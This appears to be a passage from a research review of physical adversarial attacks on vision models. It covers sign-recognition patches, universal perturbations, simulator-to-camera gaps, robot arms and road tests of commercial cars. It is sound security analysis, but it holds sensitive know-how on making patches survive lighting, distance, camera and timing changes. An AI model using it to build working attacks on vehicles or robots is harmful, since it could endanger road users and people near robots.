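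Getting the angle right mattered less than adjusting the lighting. Mean average precision (mAP), a standard detector score from 0 to 100, rises as a detector finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms. Leaving out the lighting adjustment lowered the detectors' mAP by 14 to 17 points, while moving and resizing the patch without tilting it lowered mAP by only 1 to 3 points.

An attacker might try to prepare a patch for changes in light by varying its colours or adding noise during optimisation, which is a simple form of transformation averaging. Hingun and colleagues tried both, at three strengths each, and neither made a clear difference. On the 100-class version, Faster R-CNN missed 15.4% of signs with the ordinary small patch and between 15.4% and 16.1% with patches optimised with colour changes or noise. This is possibly because the optimisation images already included realistic lighting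 for each sign, so random colour changes added little. Xu and Singh's broad mixture of distortions did help, and it prepared the perturbation for changes that were missing from its optimisation images.

### Separating the optimisation data from the test data

The 73.1% figure comes from patches that the researchers optimised and tested on synthetic signs, and the 39.2% figure comes from a different set, optimised and tested on real signs. Both the optimisation data and the test data change, so the drop does not measure how much an attacker loses by moving from synthetic signs to real ones.

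Isolating the optimisation data requires testing both sets of patches on the same real signs. Hingun and colleagues did this only for hardened detectors, meaning detectors that had gone through adversarial training, in which a model learns from perturbed examples so that it resists them. For the small patch, success was as follows:

| Hardened detector | Optimised and tested on synthetic signs | Optimised on synthetic, tested on real | Optimised and tested on real signs |
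|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 43.9% | 2.7% | 5.1% |
| YOLOF | 73.4% | 12.2% | 12.7% or 17.7% |
| DINO | 22.6% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The test images account for nearly all of the difference in success rate. On the hardened Faster R-CNN, a patch optimised on synthetic signs worked on 43.9% of synthetic signs but only 2.7% of real ones. Optimising on real signs instead raised success on real signs by 2.4 points, which almost doubles the rate but explains little of the overall gap. On DINO, the synthetic patch did slightly better on real signs than the one optimised on real signs.

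YOLOF has two figures because the paper is inconsistent. The paper's direct comparison gives 17.7% for patches optimised on real signs and 12.2% for synthetic ones. But 17.7% matches its result for the RP2 attack method, while its main results use DPatch, which reached 12.7%. If the synthetic patches also came from DPatch, the difference is only 0.5 percentage points.

These results suggest that the synthetic test mainly exaggerates how easy the signs are to attack, and that synthetic images may be nearly as useful as real ones for making a patch. The evidence for the second point is weak, because the hardened detectors resisted almost every attack, which would make any difference between the patches hard to detect. The paper has no equivalent test on ordinary detectors.

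Adversarial training worked well against the small patch. On the 100-class version, it cut the share of patched signs that Faster R-CNN missed from 15.4% to 3.8%, close to the 3.1% that the hardened model missed without a patch. On REAP-S, a stronger attack that computed a new patch for every sign succeeded on 16.0% of signs for the hardened Faster R-CNN, 28.2% for YOLOF and 2.7% for DINO. The large patch remained effective there, with success rates of 53.6% on Faster R-CNN and 64.3% on YOLOF.

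On the 100-class version, the hardened DINO model missed 9.4% of ordinary signs but only 1.8% of signs with a small patch. Hingun and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted to the patches it saw in training, and they call their conclusion about the hardened detectors tentative. When a patch covered the whole sign, the attack succeeded 66% of the time on this model, compared with about 99% or more on the others. Most of the signs on which the attack failed had shapes that the model could recognise from their outline alone.

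More recent work examines the limits of pasted patches. *AdvScene* (2026) argues that benchmarks such as REAP cannot follow one patch through a scene as the viewpoint changes, because they test fixed or separately transformed images. It reconstructs real scenes from photographs and checks whether a fixed patch stays effective under each viewing condition. *ALLUDE* (2026) adds that misplacing a patch's corners by a couple of pixels can make the patch look drastically different between frames, which would not happen to a real object.

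Simulator studies also support REAP's finding about light. *UNDREAM* (2025) reports that a patch optimised without the scene's lighting and materials often looks very different in a photorealistic simulator and works less well there. *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Based Cargo Occupancy Estimation via Differentiable 3D Simulation* (2025) compared patches optimised in flat images with patches optimised in a 3D scene, using 5,910 rendered views of cargo trailers, and also emphasises the benefits of physical realism.

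### Moving a perturbation to another dataset

REAP's real and synthetic tests used the same street scenes. Other researchers have changed the data much more, and their results seem to conflict.

Mopuri and Garg (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, found that universal perturbations were fragile when the dataset changed. They took perturbations fitted to ImageNet, a collection of object photographs, using Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' method, and applied them to Places-205, a collection of scenes such as kitchens and beaches. The share of images whose label the perturbations changed shifted by 18.9 to 30.1 percentage points, depending on the network.

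The paper's own method uses no images. It searches for a pattern that activates the network's internal filters as strongly as possible, which should obscure any image the pattern covers. The success of these patterns changed by only 4.0 to 18.6 points between the datasets.

The image-based perturbations lost more than the image-free patterns on the new dataset, but they still did better there if they started from their published rates. On the network VGG-16, the image-free pattern fell 4.0 points from 47.1% to about 43%. The image-based perturbation lost 18.9 points, so it would have fallen to about 59% from its usual published rate of 78.3%. On GoogLeNet, the same calculation gives about 50% for the image-free pattern and 54% for the image-based perturbation.

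Mopuri and Garg also changed the attacked network. For the tests on Places-205, they used networks of the same design trained on Places-205 instead of ImageNet. These networks have different weights and labels, so some of the attack's loss of effectiveness comes from poor transfer between models. The experiment cannot separate this from the effect of the new images.

Naseer and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, came closer to changing only the images. They trained neural networks called generators to produce perturbations that fooled a fixed ImageNet classifier. Some generators learned from ImageNet photographs, others from about 80,000 paintings or 50,000 comics. All were tested on ImageNet photographs. The generators fooled VGG-16, the classifier used in training, on 99.6% of photographs after learning from paintings, 99.8% after comics and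 99.8% after ImageNet. For ResNet-152, a larger classifier, the figures were 98.0%, 94.2% and 99.0%.

Changing the target model reduced the attacks' success far more than changing the data did. Generators trained against VGG-16 succeeded on only 47.9% to 58.2% of photographs when the target was ResNet-152, and the generator trained on comics did better than the one trained on ImageNet.

These classifiers had all learned from ImageNet, which gave the generators indirect access to it. To remove that access, the researchers trained generators against a network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays, then used them to attack ImageNet classifiers. With the same limit on pixel changes, the success rate fell to between 20.5% and 48.5%, while random noise of the same size changed 17.1% to 23.6% of labels. Against an unknown model from an unrelated field, the attack therefore worked better than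 noise, but its success rate was far below the roughly 99% reported in the paper's abstract.

Another difference from the work of Mopuri and Garg is that a generator produces a new pattern for each photograph. It can therefore adapt to an unfamiliar image, unlike a universal perturbation or a printed patch.

Both of these studies attacked image classifiers that are now mainly of historical interest. *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, 2024) attacked a YOLOv3 detector and tested changes in distance, vehicle and sensor. It used videos of nine military and civilian vehicles driving in circles at distances of 1,000 to 4,500 metres. The researchers had full access to the detector and added a faint, fixed pattern to the whole frame.

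They optimised the pattern only on daytime infrared videos taken at 1,500 metres. At the seven other distances, it lowered the detector's average mAP from 0.55 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average reduction was 88.6%, ranging from 77.8% at 2,500 metres to 100% at 4,500 metres. The abstract gives a median reduction above 95%, but the median of the results by distance is about 90%. Randomly shuffling the pattern's pixels cut the reduction to 16%, so the pattern's structure mattered. A pattern optimised on two vehicles also worked on the other seven, with an average reduction of 97.4%.

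Several features of the design helped the attack. The detector and the perturbation stayed the same, and the videos at different distances shared the same vehicles, sensor and general setting. During optimisation, the researchers randomly resized the images to between 75% and 150%. If the camera's field of view was fixed, this range covers the change in apparent size between about 1,000 and 2,000 metres, though the attack worked well beyond that. Most importantly, the pattern covered the frame at full resolution at every distance. A patch on a vehicle would shrink with the vehicle, so these results do not show that one viewing distance is enough for a physical patch.

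The attack was much less effective when the sensor or time of day changed. The pattern optimised on daytime infrared lowered mAP by 39% on night-time infrared and 29% on visible light. The pattern optimised on visible light lowered it by only 7% and 2% on the two infrared sets. But van Lier and colleagues had trained a separate detector for each set, so the detector changed along with the images, as it had in the experiments by Mopuri and Garg.

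| Study | Change in images | Change in attacked model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mopuri and Garg | Objects to scenes | Same design, retrained on scenes | Success changed by 19 to 30 points for image-based patterns |
| Naseer and colleagues | Paintings or comics to photographs | None | Success within 5 points of that from photographs |
| Naseer and colleagues | Paintings, comics or X-rays to photographs | From an X-ray network to ImageNet classifiers | 21% to 48% success |
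| van Lier and colleagues | One distance to seven others | None | mAP still fell by 89% on average |
| van Lier and colleagues | Another sensor or time of day | Separately trained detector | mAP fell by only 2% to 42% |

Differences in experimental design explain most of the conflict between these results. Attacks kept working despite large changes in the images when the model stayed the same, but became much weaker when the model changed too. This fits the geometric explanation, in which a universal perturbation depends mainly on the shape of a network's decision boundaries. The images may still matter, because none of these experiments held the model fixed while changing the streets, weather and time of day that a car's camera would see.

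### How the choice of score changes the answer

Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022) ran such a test in a driving simulator in *A Human-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems*. They also argued that mAP is a poor way to score attacks, since an attack that hides every object and one that fills the image with false objects can both push it to zero. mAP can also stay at zero while the attack grows stronger, because it does not measure whether the detector reports a false dog with 60% or 99% confidence.

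Their other objection is that mAP mixes two kinds of error. Let $O(x)$ be the detector's output on a clean image, $O(x')$ its output on the perturbed image and $O_{true}$ the correct output. Then

$$O(x')-O_{true}=\big[O(x')-O(x)\big]+\big[O(x)-O_{true}\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the attack, and the second is the error the detector makes without it. mAP compares the perturbed output with the correct one, so it measures both together. In the TNO results, the detector's mAP at 4,500 metres was only 0.10 before the attack, so the 100% reduction there is much weaker evidence of the attack's effect than the 90% reduction at 1,000 metres, where mAP started at 0.86. The attack success rate mostly avoids this problem because it counts only objects that the detector finds in the clean image.

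Wu and colleagues proposed other measures, including the average change in the detector's confidence and the number of boxes it reports. They used them to evaluate an attack designed to create false objects. They optimised one perturbation on a 30-second video from a single simulated map, then tested it against the same detector on that map and six others, which covered different kinds of road, weather and time of day.

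On the original map, the detector reported an average of 346 boxes per frame. On the other six, it reported between 25 and 100, a drop of 71% to 93%. The average change in confidence fell much less, from 7.1 to between 3.8 and 6.2, or by 13% to 46%. (These values are measured before the detector converts its scores to probabilities, so they can exceed 1.) How much weaker the perturbation appears on the other maps therefore depends on the measure. The number of boxes is probably more sensitive because the detector reports a box only when its confidence passes a threshold, so a modest loss of confidence can put many boxes below it.

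Another of their measures is the share of reported boxes that match the detector's clean output, which was 0.08% on the original map and at most 11.2% on the others. False boxes count in the total, so hundreds of them make the share tiny even if the detector still finds the real objects. The low shares therefore don't show that the attack hid nearly every real object.

The choice of measure should depend on what the system being tested does with the output. A count of false boxes is useful if false obstacles make a vehicle brake, but it doesn't measure how often the vehicle misses a stop sign. Wu and colleagues also demonstrated their attack on a live camera stream, but they did not measure how the stream's frames differed from the images used to optimise the attack, or how much less successful the attack was on the stream.

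### Video the attacker has not seen

Even without an attack, a model can label consecutive video frames differently when they look almost identical to a person. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) built two collections totalling 3,139 sets of neighbouring frames that human reviewers had confirmed were similar. They compared a model's accuracy on one chosen frame with its accuracy on the worst frame within ten frames (about a third of a second) on either side. Median accuracy fell by 16 points on one collection and 10 on the other. For three object detectors, mean average precision fell by a median of 14 points.

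The models are old and the measure uses the worst frame, so these figures don't represent ordinary performance today. But they show that a run without the perturbation matters for video too, especially if a tester counts an attack as successful whenever the detector fails on at least one frame of a short clip.

Video classifiers also pose a timing problem for attackers. A system that recognises actions often analyses a short window of frames, then moves the window forward. An attacker who adds a sequence of perturbations to the video doesn't know where each window will start. Li, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, studied this with C3D, a classifier that takes 16 frames at a time. They computed perturbations for the same frame at the fifth and ninth positions in a window, and the correlation between the two averaged only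 0.39.

They then tested universal perturbations, meant to make the classifier miss one chosen action in unseen videos. When the perturbation lined up with the window, the classifier mislabeled 84.5% of clips of people applying lipstick in UCF-101, a collection of videos of everyday activities. The average over all 16 possible starting points was 68.3%. On Jester, a collection of hand gestures, the average was 52.4% for clips of a hand sliding to the right.

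This loss arises entirely because the classifier divides up the video differently from the way the attacker assumed, since the scenes and camera are unchanged. Li and colleagues therefore optimised over all 16 starting points, much as transformation averaging optimises over many views. This raised the averages to 84% for lipstick and 85.1% for the sliding hand. A single pattern repeated on every frame, which doesn't depend on timing, did about as well on both. It was weaker for shaking hands, a gesture with a more distinctive movement, reaching 70.9% against 79.0% for the changing pattern.

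Unknown timing is therefore a weak defence against an attacker who expects it. However, this result assumes the attacker has full access to the classifier and can alter the video digitally. The rates also include the few clips that the classifier would have got wrong without an attack. Its accuracy on clean clips was 96.1% for UCF-101 and 90.0% for Jester.

In *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences*, Jacob, Shao and Kasneci (2025) use "universal" narrowly, to mean one pattern for all the frames of a single clip. The pattern is faint, concentrated in the background, and meant to stop the detector Mask R-CNN from finding objects. They used surveillance footage from three public collections. On one of them, PETS 2009, the detector reported only 6% as many boxes with the pattern as without it, and on street-corner webcam footage it reported 19% as many.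 With the best competing method, the figures were 63% and 34%.

Jacob and colleagues optimised and scored each pattern on frames of the same clip and report no results for a separate clip. The distribution $\mu$ in the original definition is therefore a single piece of video. Their figures measure how well one pattern can fit many similar frames, not how it would perform an hour later, when the light and the people in view have changed. With a fixed camera, the background would stay in the same place, so the pattern might keep much of its effect. Jacob and colleagues note that their method assumes a static camera, which rules out the view from a moving car.

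## Physical trials and the step from simulator to camera

When a digital test and a physical trial of the same attack give different results, it helps to know which physical effects the digital test simulated. The simplest digital tests shrink a patch to fit a person or sign, perhaps rotate it and vary its brightness, and paste it into a photograph.

### From the printer to the finished image

Printers cannot reproduce every colour a screen can show, so a strong red or green may print duller than the version the attacker optimised. Some attack methods penalise colours that print badly, but a simple simulation still inserts the remaining colours unchanged. None of the trials below isolates the effect of printing, because the lens, sensor and lighting also affect a photograph of a print.

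Distance shrinks the pattern, which simple simulations copy, and puts more air in front of it, which they usually ignore. Air scatters some of the pattern's light away and scatters skylight towards the camera. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, describe the colour of an object at distance $d$ as

$$I_d = I_0\,e^{-\beta d} + S\,(1-e^{-\beta d})$$

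where $I_0$ is its colour close up, $S$ is the colour of the sky behind it and $\beta$ is the rate at which the air scatters light. The difference between any two colours in the pattern therefore shrinks by the factor $e^{-\beta d}$. In clear air this hardly matters at the range of a street camera. If visibility is 10 kilometres, contrast falls by less than 2% over 40 metres, but in fog with visibility of 200 metres it falls by more than half.

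Blur also matters more at a distance. Many cameras have a filter that spreads the light slightly before it reaches the sensor, which prevents false stripes in fine textures, and each sensor element then averages the light that falls on it. The resulting blur has a fixed size on the sensor, so if it spans two pixels, it covers 1% of the height of a patch 200 pixels tall and 10% of one 20 pixels tall. Shrinking a patch in software also removes detail, but it doesn't reproduce the blur of a particular camera. Simple simulations also tend to leave out motion blur.

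Exposure can erase parts of a pattern. If a camera doubles the brightness of a patch, areas at 60% and 90% of full brightness both come out white, and the edge between them disappears. A random brightness change simulates this only if the software also clips values above white. Even without clipping, lower contrast can weaken a patch, as REAP's lighting results suggested.

A flat patch looks narrower as the camera moves to the side. At 60 degrees from head-on it appears half as wide, and at 80 degrees about a sixth as wide. A simulation can reproduce this by tilting the patch, but not by rotating it within the picture. In *Beyond the Patch*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of angle in a simulator. They attacked a robot whose neural network turns images from a camera on its wrist directly into movements. At angles below 10 degrees, the robot's gripper went to the flat patch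 in 73% of runs. Between 70 and 90 degrees, it did so in only 10.6%. The success rate for a solid object covered in an adversarial texture fell less, from 78% to 34.2%. When every failure to reach the intended target was counted as a success for the attack, even if the gripper didn't go to the patch, the flat patch's success rate fell from 77% to 44.2%.

The image signal processor comes last, and simple simulations usually leave it out. Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) tested its effect in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*. They photographed images on a monitor, added faint perturbations to the camera's raw readings, and passed the results through each of four processors, two of them commercial chips, and then through the same classifier. Perturbations made for one of the chips, the ARM Mali C71, produced the intended wrong label on 94.4% of images processed by that chip. With the other three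 processors, the same perturbations caused an error of any kind on only 14.5% to 34.3% of images.

The error rate also depended on which processor the perturbations were made for and which they were tested on. One processor only filled in the missing colours, and another did this and then smoothed away noise. Perturbations made for the smoothing processor caused errors on 94.3% of images processed without smoothing, but those made for the other processor caused errors on only 40.4% of images processed with it. Presumably a pattern that survives smoothing also works without it, while one made without smoothing often depends on detail that smoothing removes.

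Phan and colleagues also made perturbations that worked with one processor but caused errors less than 5% of the time with any of the others. They got a similar result for lenses. A test on one camera is therefore weak evidence about another, even if both run the same classifier.

### Why the mismatch grows with distance

Cheng and colleagues measured how well simply shrinking an image imitates a distant print. They printed 54 images, photographed them at seven distances from 4 to 40 metres over five days, and compared the photographs with software versions of the same images. On the nine images kept for testing, the error of simple shrinking grew from about 0.11 at short range to about 0.16 at long range. They also built a simulation that added haze, blur and the camera's adjustments to colour and sharpness, and its error stayed near 0.11 at every distance.

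Removing the camera adjustments, the blur and the haze one after another raised the average error from 0.11 to 0.12, 0.13 and 0.14, so no single effect explains the mismatch. The haze component helped about as much as the others, which is surprising over 40 metres of ordinary air. Because it was fitted to photographs, it may have accounted for other losses of contrast, such as stray light in the lens.

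About 0.11 of the error was already present at 4 metres, so much of it has little to do with distance. Printing and lighting are likely causes, but the experiment cannot separate their effects. The researchers also discarded photographs with reflections or shadows, so the mismatch on an ordinary street is probably larger.

The researchers then photographed people holding printed patches at distances from 3.5 to 41 metres and ran the detector YOLOv5 on the pictures. When they had optimised the patch by simulating distance with simple shrinking, the detector missed 22% of people on average. It missed 65% with the better simulation of distance, and 74% after a further change that balanced short and long range. The final patch had averaged 73% in simulation, so a simulation that includes the right effects can predict the average physical result well.

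The older method's success rate fell from 22% to 10% when the researchers made the random changes in colour and noise three times stronger during optimisation, and to 8% when they made them ten times stronger. Transformation averaging prepares a pattern only for the kinds of change included in the optimisation. Random colour changes didn't help in REAP either.

Cheng and colleagues warn that detectors may have falsely seemed robust at long range because older patches failed there. Their results support this, at least for the detectors they tested. When an older patch fails at 30 metres, it may be because the attacker simulated distance badly.

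Near and far views can also require different patterns. The researchers optimised two patches from different random starting points, without the balancing step, and found that one worked better close up and the other far away. This fits the suggestion by Lu, Sibai and colleagues in 2017 that each perturbation works best at a particular distance.

Changing the camera made little difference in these trials. The final patch averaged 74% success with the original phone and 68% and 72% with two others. Changing the detector mattered much more, with success between 26% and 63% on six detectors that the researchers had not optimised the patch for.

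These percentages count everyone the detector missed, including people it would have missed without a patch. In a separate test at 50 metres, the detector missed 98% of people who carried no patch, so the patch's 100% success rate at that distance is almost meaningless. There were also only three independent trials, each with a different person and place, although the researchers took about 30 photographs at each distance in each trial.

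### Six cameras and one scene

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) report a larger difference between cameras in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*. They photographed the same scene with a Sony camera, a Canon camera and four phones. One person in the scene carried a patch and another, the control, did not. For each patch they took 20 photographs per camera, five in each of four sessions, and ran YOLOv5 on them.

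An older patch, AdvPatch, succeeded on 35% of the Canon's photographs, 20% each of the Sony's, Huawei's and Samsung's, 10% of the Redmi's and none of the iPhone's. A patch of random noise never worked. The researchers' own patch, which they designed to work on unfamiliar cameras, succeeded on 90% to 100% of the photographs from each camera.

AdvPatch averaged 17.5% over the six cameras, close to its 19.7% in a digital test. Results varied so much between cameras that a tester with only one might have concluded that the attack was stronger in the physical world (with the Canon) or that it had stopped working (with the iPhone).

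However, 20 photographs per camera are too few to establish how much the cameras differ. If AdvPatch worked equally well on all six, chance alone would produce differences at least this large in roughly 9% of such experiments, even if every photograph were independent, and photographs from the same session probably aren't. Zero successes in 20 independent photographs would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%, or up to about 53% if each of the four sessions counts as one observation. The phones and cameras may well differ as much as they did in these trials, but confirming it would take more sessions in more places.

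T-SEA, another older patch, succeeded on 44.5% of people in the digital test, but on 5% of the iPhone's photographs and none from the other five cameras in the physical test. The researchers attribute this drop to scoring. T-SEA often makes the detector draw several boxes on one person, and in the physical test they counted the person as detected even if a box covered only half the body. The paper gives an overlap threshold of 0.6 for the digital test. If a box needed that much overlap to count as a detection, a half-body box counted as a success for the attack in the digital test but as a failure in the physical test.

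Cheng and colleagues' work on distance supports this explanation. They also printed a T-SEA patch and tested it on YOLOv5, counting a detection only if the overlap was at least 0.5. The patch succeeded on 42% of people on average, although it may have covered more of the body. In another test, they covered a person in adversarial clothing and changed only the required overlap. Lowering it from 0.5 to zero reduced success on YOLOv5 from 76% to 38%, because the detector was finding small human-like shapes in the pattern itself. The same change reduced success on two other detectors by only 3 to 6 percentage points.

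The right rule depends on the system under test. A car that brakes for any box labelled "person" may stop for a box around half a body, but a system that estimates a pedestrian's distance from the height of the box could badly misjudge it.

### Whether image processing weakens attacks

Wei and colleagues say that a camera's image processing inherently weakens attacks, and they describe the processor as a natural defender. They also tested older patches digitally, with and without four simulated processor settings, and these results do not support the claim:

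| Pattern | Success without simulated processing | Success with simulated processing |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 7.3% | 8.5% to 14.9% |
| AdvPatch | 19.7% | 22.9% to 38.3% |
| AdvT-shirt | 14.6% | 14.1% to 21.9% |
| AdvCloak | 12.6% | 15.8% to 30.4% |
| NAP | 7.4% | 8.8% to 16.9% |
| LAP | 5.6% | 10.1% to 17.2% |
| TC-EGA | 8.8% | 13.3% to 20.3% |
| T-SEA | 44.5% | 44.7% to 53.0% |

Success rose in 31 of the 32 comparisons. The exception was a fall of half a point for AdvT-shirt.

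Part of the rise probably did not come from the adversarial patterns. Random noise also succeeded more often after processing, twice as often under one setting, so the processing itself may have made people harder to detect. Subtracting random noise's success rate roughly corrects for this. AdvPatch's lead over noise still grew with processing, from 12.4 points to between 14.4 and 23.4. T-SEA's lead showed little consistent change, going from 37.2 points to between 33.8 and 41.7.

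The T-SEA results give the claim some support. The detector's average precision, the score behind mAP, improved from 21.2 to between 22.8 and 27.0 after processing. But T-SEA lowers this score largely by creating extra false boxes, so processing may have removed some of those boxes without helping the detector find more people.

When the researchers applied JPEG compression to their physical photographs, the success rate of two simplified versions of their patch rose from about 70% to about 90%. This result is also hard to reconcile with a general protective effect.

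The evidence from Phan and colleagues is compatible with this. Their perturbations were faint and fitted to one processor, so they usually failed on a different one. A bold printed patch has less fine detail to lose, and a processor that sharpens edges or increases contrast might strengthen it. The effect of processing therefore seems to depend on the pattern and the camera, so defenders should not rely on processing for protection.

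The simulated processor varied six settings for colour, tone and noise removal. It did not model exposure time, aperture or sensor sensitivity, any of which could have contributed to the differences between the six real cameras.

Adversarial training protected the detector much better in the photographs, reducing attack success to 11% or less. Oddly, the hardened detectors scored higher in digital tests on people with patches (average precision of about 92 to 96) than on people without them (about 84). Like the hardened DINO in REAP, they may have overfitted to the patches they saw in training.

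### The same attack in a simulator and in front of a camera

Simulators can reproduce angle, distance and lighting much better than pasting a patch into a photograph. Two papers from 2026 each compare an attack's results in simulation with its physical results. Lee and colleagues printed their textures onto a cube and a cylinder, placed the objects near a real robot, and ran 30 trials per object in each of two settings. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) optimised vehicle camouflage in the CARLA driving simulator, then applied it to a 1:18 scale model and photographed the model.

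| Test | Success in simulator | Success with real camera | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues: cube, robot reaching for a soup can | 80.6% | 73.3% | 7.3 |
| Lee and colleagues: cylinder, soup can | 84.6% | 76.7% | 7.9 |
| Lee and colleagues: cube, robot reaching for a cube-shaped object | 83.0% | 60.0% | 23.0 |
| Lee and colleagues: cylinder, cube-shaped object | 85.4% | 63.3% | 22.1 |
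| Liu and colleagues: detectors used for optimisation | 76.8% | 65.7% | 11.1 |
| Liu and colleagues: other convolutional detectors | 82.1% | 72.8% | 9.3 |
| Liu and colleagues: transformer detectors | 80.0% | 70.6% | 9.4 |

Lee and colleagues call their loss slight and attribute it to lighting, shadows and printing quality. That fits the soup-can setting, where 30 trials are too few to distinguish a drop of 7 or 8 points from chance. Chance would not readily explain the drop of 22 or 23 points in the other setting.

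Steady light is unlikely to be the main cause, because the attack worked about as well as before in lighting tests at several dim and bright levels. The robot failed to reach its target in 67% to 73% of trials in the soup-can setting and 60% to 67% in the other. Moving light from a monitor weakened the attack more, reducing failures to 50% in both settings. Print quality also seems unlikely to explain why the attack weakened so much more in one setting than in the other, unless the prints differed. Something about the second scene or target may have made the attack harder, but the trials don't show what.

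The results also lack real-robot trials with an ordinary object in place of the adversarial one. The robot had learned its task in simulation, so it may have failed some real trials without any attack. If so, the adversarial objects lost more of their effect than the table suggests.

Other robot studies, which test vision-language-action models, have mixed results. These models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed a small textured ball in the view of two such models. In simulation, the ball reduced the models' average task success by 31.2% to 39.9%. The paper reports a "sim-to-real transfer rate" of 81.4% to 82.2% on a real two-armed robot, which suggests that the ball kept about four fifths of its simulated effect.

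A physical patch can work very well under easy viewing conditions. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports that a printed patch reduced a real robot arm's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. The researchers kept the 18-centimetre patch roughly facing an overhead camera, which removed most of the loss from viewing angle. Because the paper also reports success rates without the patch, readers can calculate that the patch added about 60 and 50 failures per 100 runs.

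In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) report a larger gap, between patches optimised on simulated video and patches optimised on video of real robots. They label the first set of results "simulated" and the second "physical", but they tested all the patches behind their main figures in a simulator, so the gap doesn't measure the step from simulator to real robot. One model completed 98.25% of its tasks without a patch, 5.75% with the patch from simulated video and 40.25% with the patch from real video.

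The researchers attribute the gap to the greater clutter, noise, motion blur and perspective distortion in real video. All four are plausible causes, since they make the optimisation data differ from the simulated frames on which the patch has to work. But the surrogate model changed along with the images, as in several of the digital experiments. The surrogate used with simulated video had received extra training on tasks from the simulator, while the one used with real video had not. The researchers also mention that a real robot's smoothed movements can compensate for some bad decisions, which may be true but cannot explain results from a simulator.

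The gap also varied across target models. On $\pi_0$, which has a different design, both patches were weak. The patch from real video did slightly better, reducing task success from 92% to 83.5%, while the patch from simulated video reduced it to 86%.

Lu, Yu and colleagues tested the attack on a real robot, which tried three tasks three times each and failed every time. This shows that the attack can work outside a simulator, but nine failures in nine attempts are compatible with a true failure rate as low as about 72%. Nine runs are also too few to compare lighting conditions, viewing angles or patch positions.

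### What a scale model leaves out

Liu and colleagues attribute their drop of about 10 points mainly to differences between the scenes in CARLA and the places where they photographed the model car. They had optimised the camouflage at 60 simulated locations and tested it at 20 others, under four kinds of lighting and at distances from 5 to 40 metres. None of these locations copied the physical test site. Their explanation is reasonable, but they didn't test it, and the printed film, the camera and the car itself also changed between the simulated and physical tests. Rebuilding the test site in the simulator, which they suggest as future work, would help to test the explanation, because most of the gap should disappear if the scenes were the main cause.

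Some of their real-camera successes might also have occurred without the camouflage. An image counts as a success when the detector's confidence in the vehicle is below 50%, even if it would have been below 50% anyway. This could happen if the detector is less sure about a model car than about a full-size one.

A 1:18 model photographed from 1 metre fills about as much of the frame as a full-size car at 18 metres, which makes it convenient for testing viewing angle and apparent size. But the light passes through 1 metre of air instead of 18, which removes almost all the effect of fog. The camera also has to focus at close range, so parts of the model may be blurred where a real car would be sharp. Printing is harder too, because a detail 1 centimetre wide on a full-size car is only about half a millimetre wide on the model. These differences could make the attack look either stronger or weaker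 than it would be on a real car.

A stationary model car also cannot show how road speed, vibration, dirt or changing reflections would affect a full-size body. Because the photographs were separate, the trial did not test how another car's tracker or brakes would respond.

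## Road tests of commercial vehicles

Unlike a test on a scale model, a test on a production car includes a full-size sign, outdoor light, and the car's own camera, image processor and software. The tester can't inspect the software, and often the only output is a symbol on the dashboard, which shows whether the car recognised a sign during a pass but not which stage of processing resisted the attack.

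### Thirty combinations on four car models

The main evidence comes from *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which Wang, Xie and colleagues presented at the NDSS computer security conference in 2025. They tested four recent car models and estimate that their setup represents at least 33.2% of the commercial sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They applied three published attacks to stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs, computing each attack against two open surrogate detectors.

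Crossing all of these would give 48 combinations, but the study reports 30, presumably because not every car reads both kinds of sign. The researchers drove the car past the sign three times for each combination.

The attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked on every run in the other two. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% on academic models in the papers that introduced the attacks.

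If each run had independently had a 51.6% chance of success, about three of the 30 combinations would have failed all three runs by chance. The other 25 failures need another explanation. The two successes are equally hard to explain with a single overall rate. If every run had a 6.67% chance of success, only about one combination in 3,400 would succeed three times in a row. Success evidently depended on the combination and hardly at all on the run, so the 6.67% average describes none of the 30 combinations well. For the owner of the vulnerable car, the relevant success rate is 100%, which is higher than the original papers' results would suggest.

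UC Irvine, where most of the researchers work, emphasised the vehicles' vulnerability more than their resistance in its press release (UC Irvine, 2025). The release described low-cost attacks that can make signs undetectable to some vehicles and make nonexistent signs appear to others. The study's two reliable successes are enough to show that such attacks are possible, but the attacks it tested usually failed.

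### How a car remembers a sign

Wang and colleagues propose that part of the explanation is spatial memorisation, in which a vehicle retains a detected sign until it has passed the sign's location. This feature is useful because a speed limit still applies after a lorry blocks the sign from view.

The basic test for memorisation is to let a car detect a sign, take the sign out of view, and watch whether the dashboard keeps showing it. A car that judges each frame separately would drop the symbol almost at once. A simple timer would clear it after a while, even if the car stood still. A spatial memory would clear it when the car passed the place where the sign had stood. Three of the four cars tested had a spatial memory.

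On such a car, one early detection can be enough for the whole approach, even if the detector misses the sign in every later frame.

Signs stored in a car's memory from the previous pass can also spoil a test. If a clean sign is still in memory, an attack meant to hide the sign will appear to fail, and if a false sign is, the next attack will appear to succeed. Testers therefore need to clear the car's memory between runs, for example by driving well away from the site.

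### Scoring a whole approach

Memorisation makes one of the two main kinds of attack on sign recognition harder and the other easier. An attack that hides a real sign has to suppress it at every moment when the car might otherwise detect it, while an attack that creates a false sign has to work only once. Wang and colleagues account for this difference with new measures that score an attack over the whole approach to a sign, rather than by the share of frames in which the detector errs.

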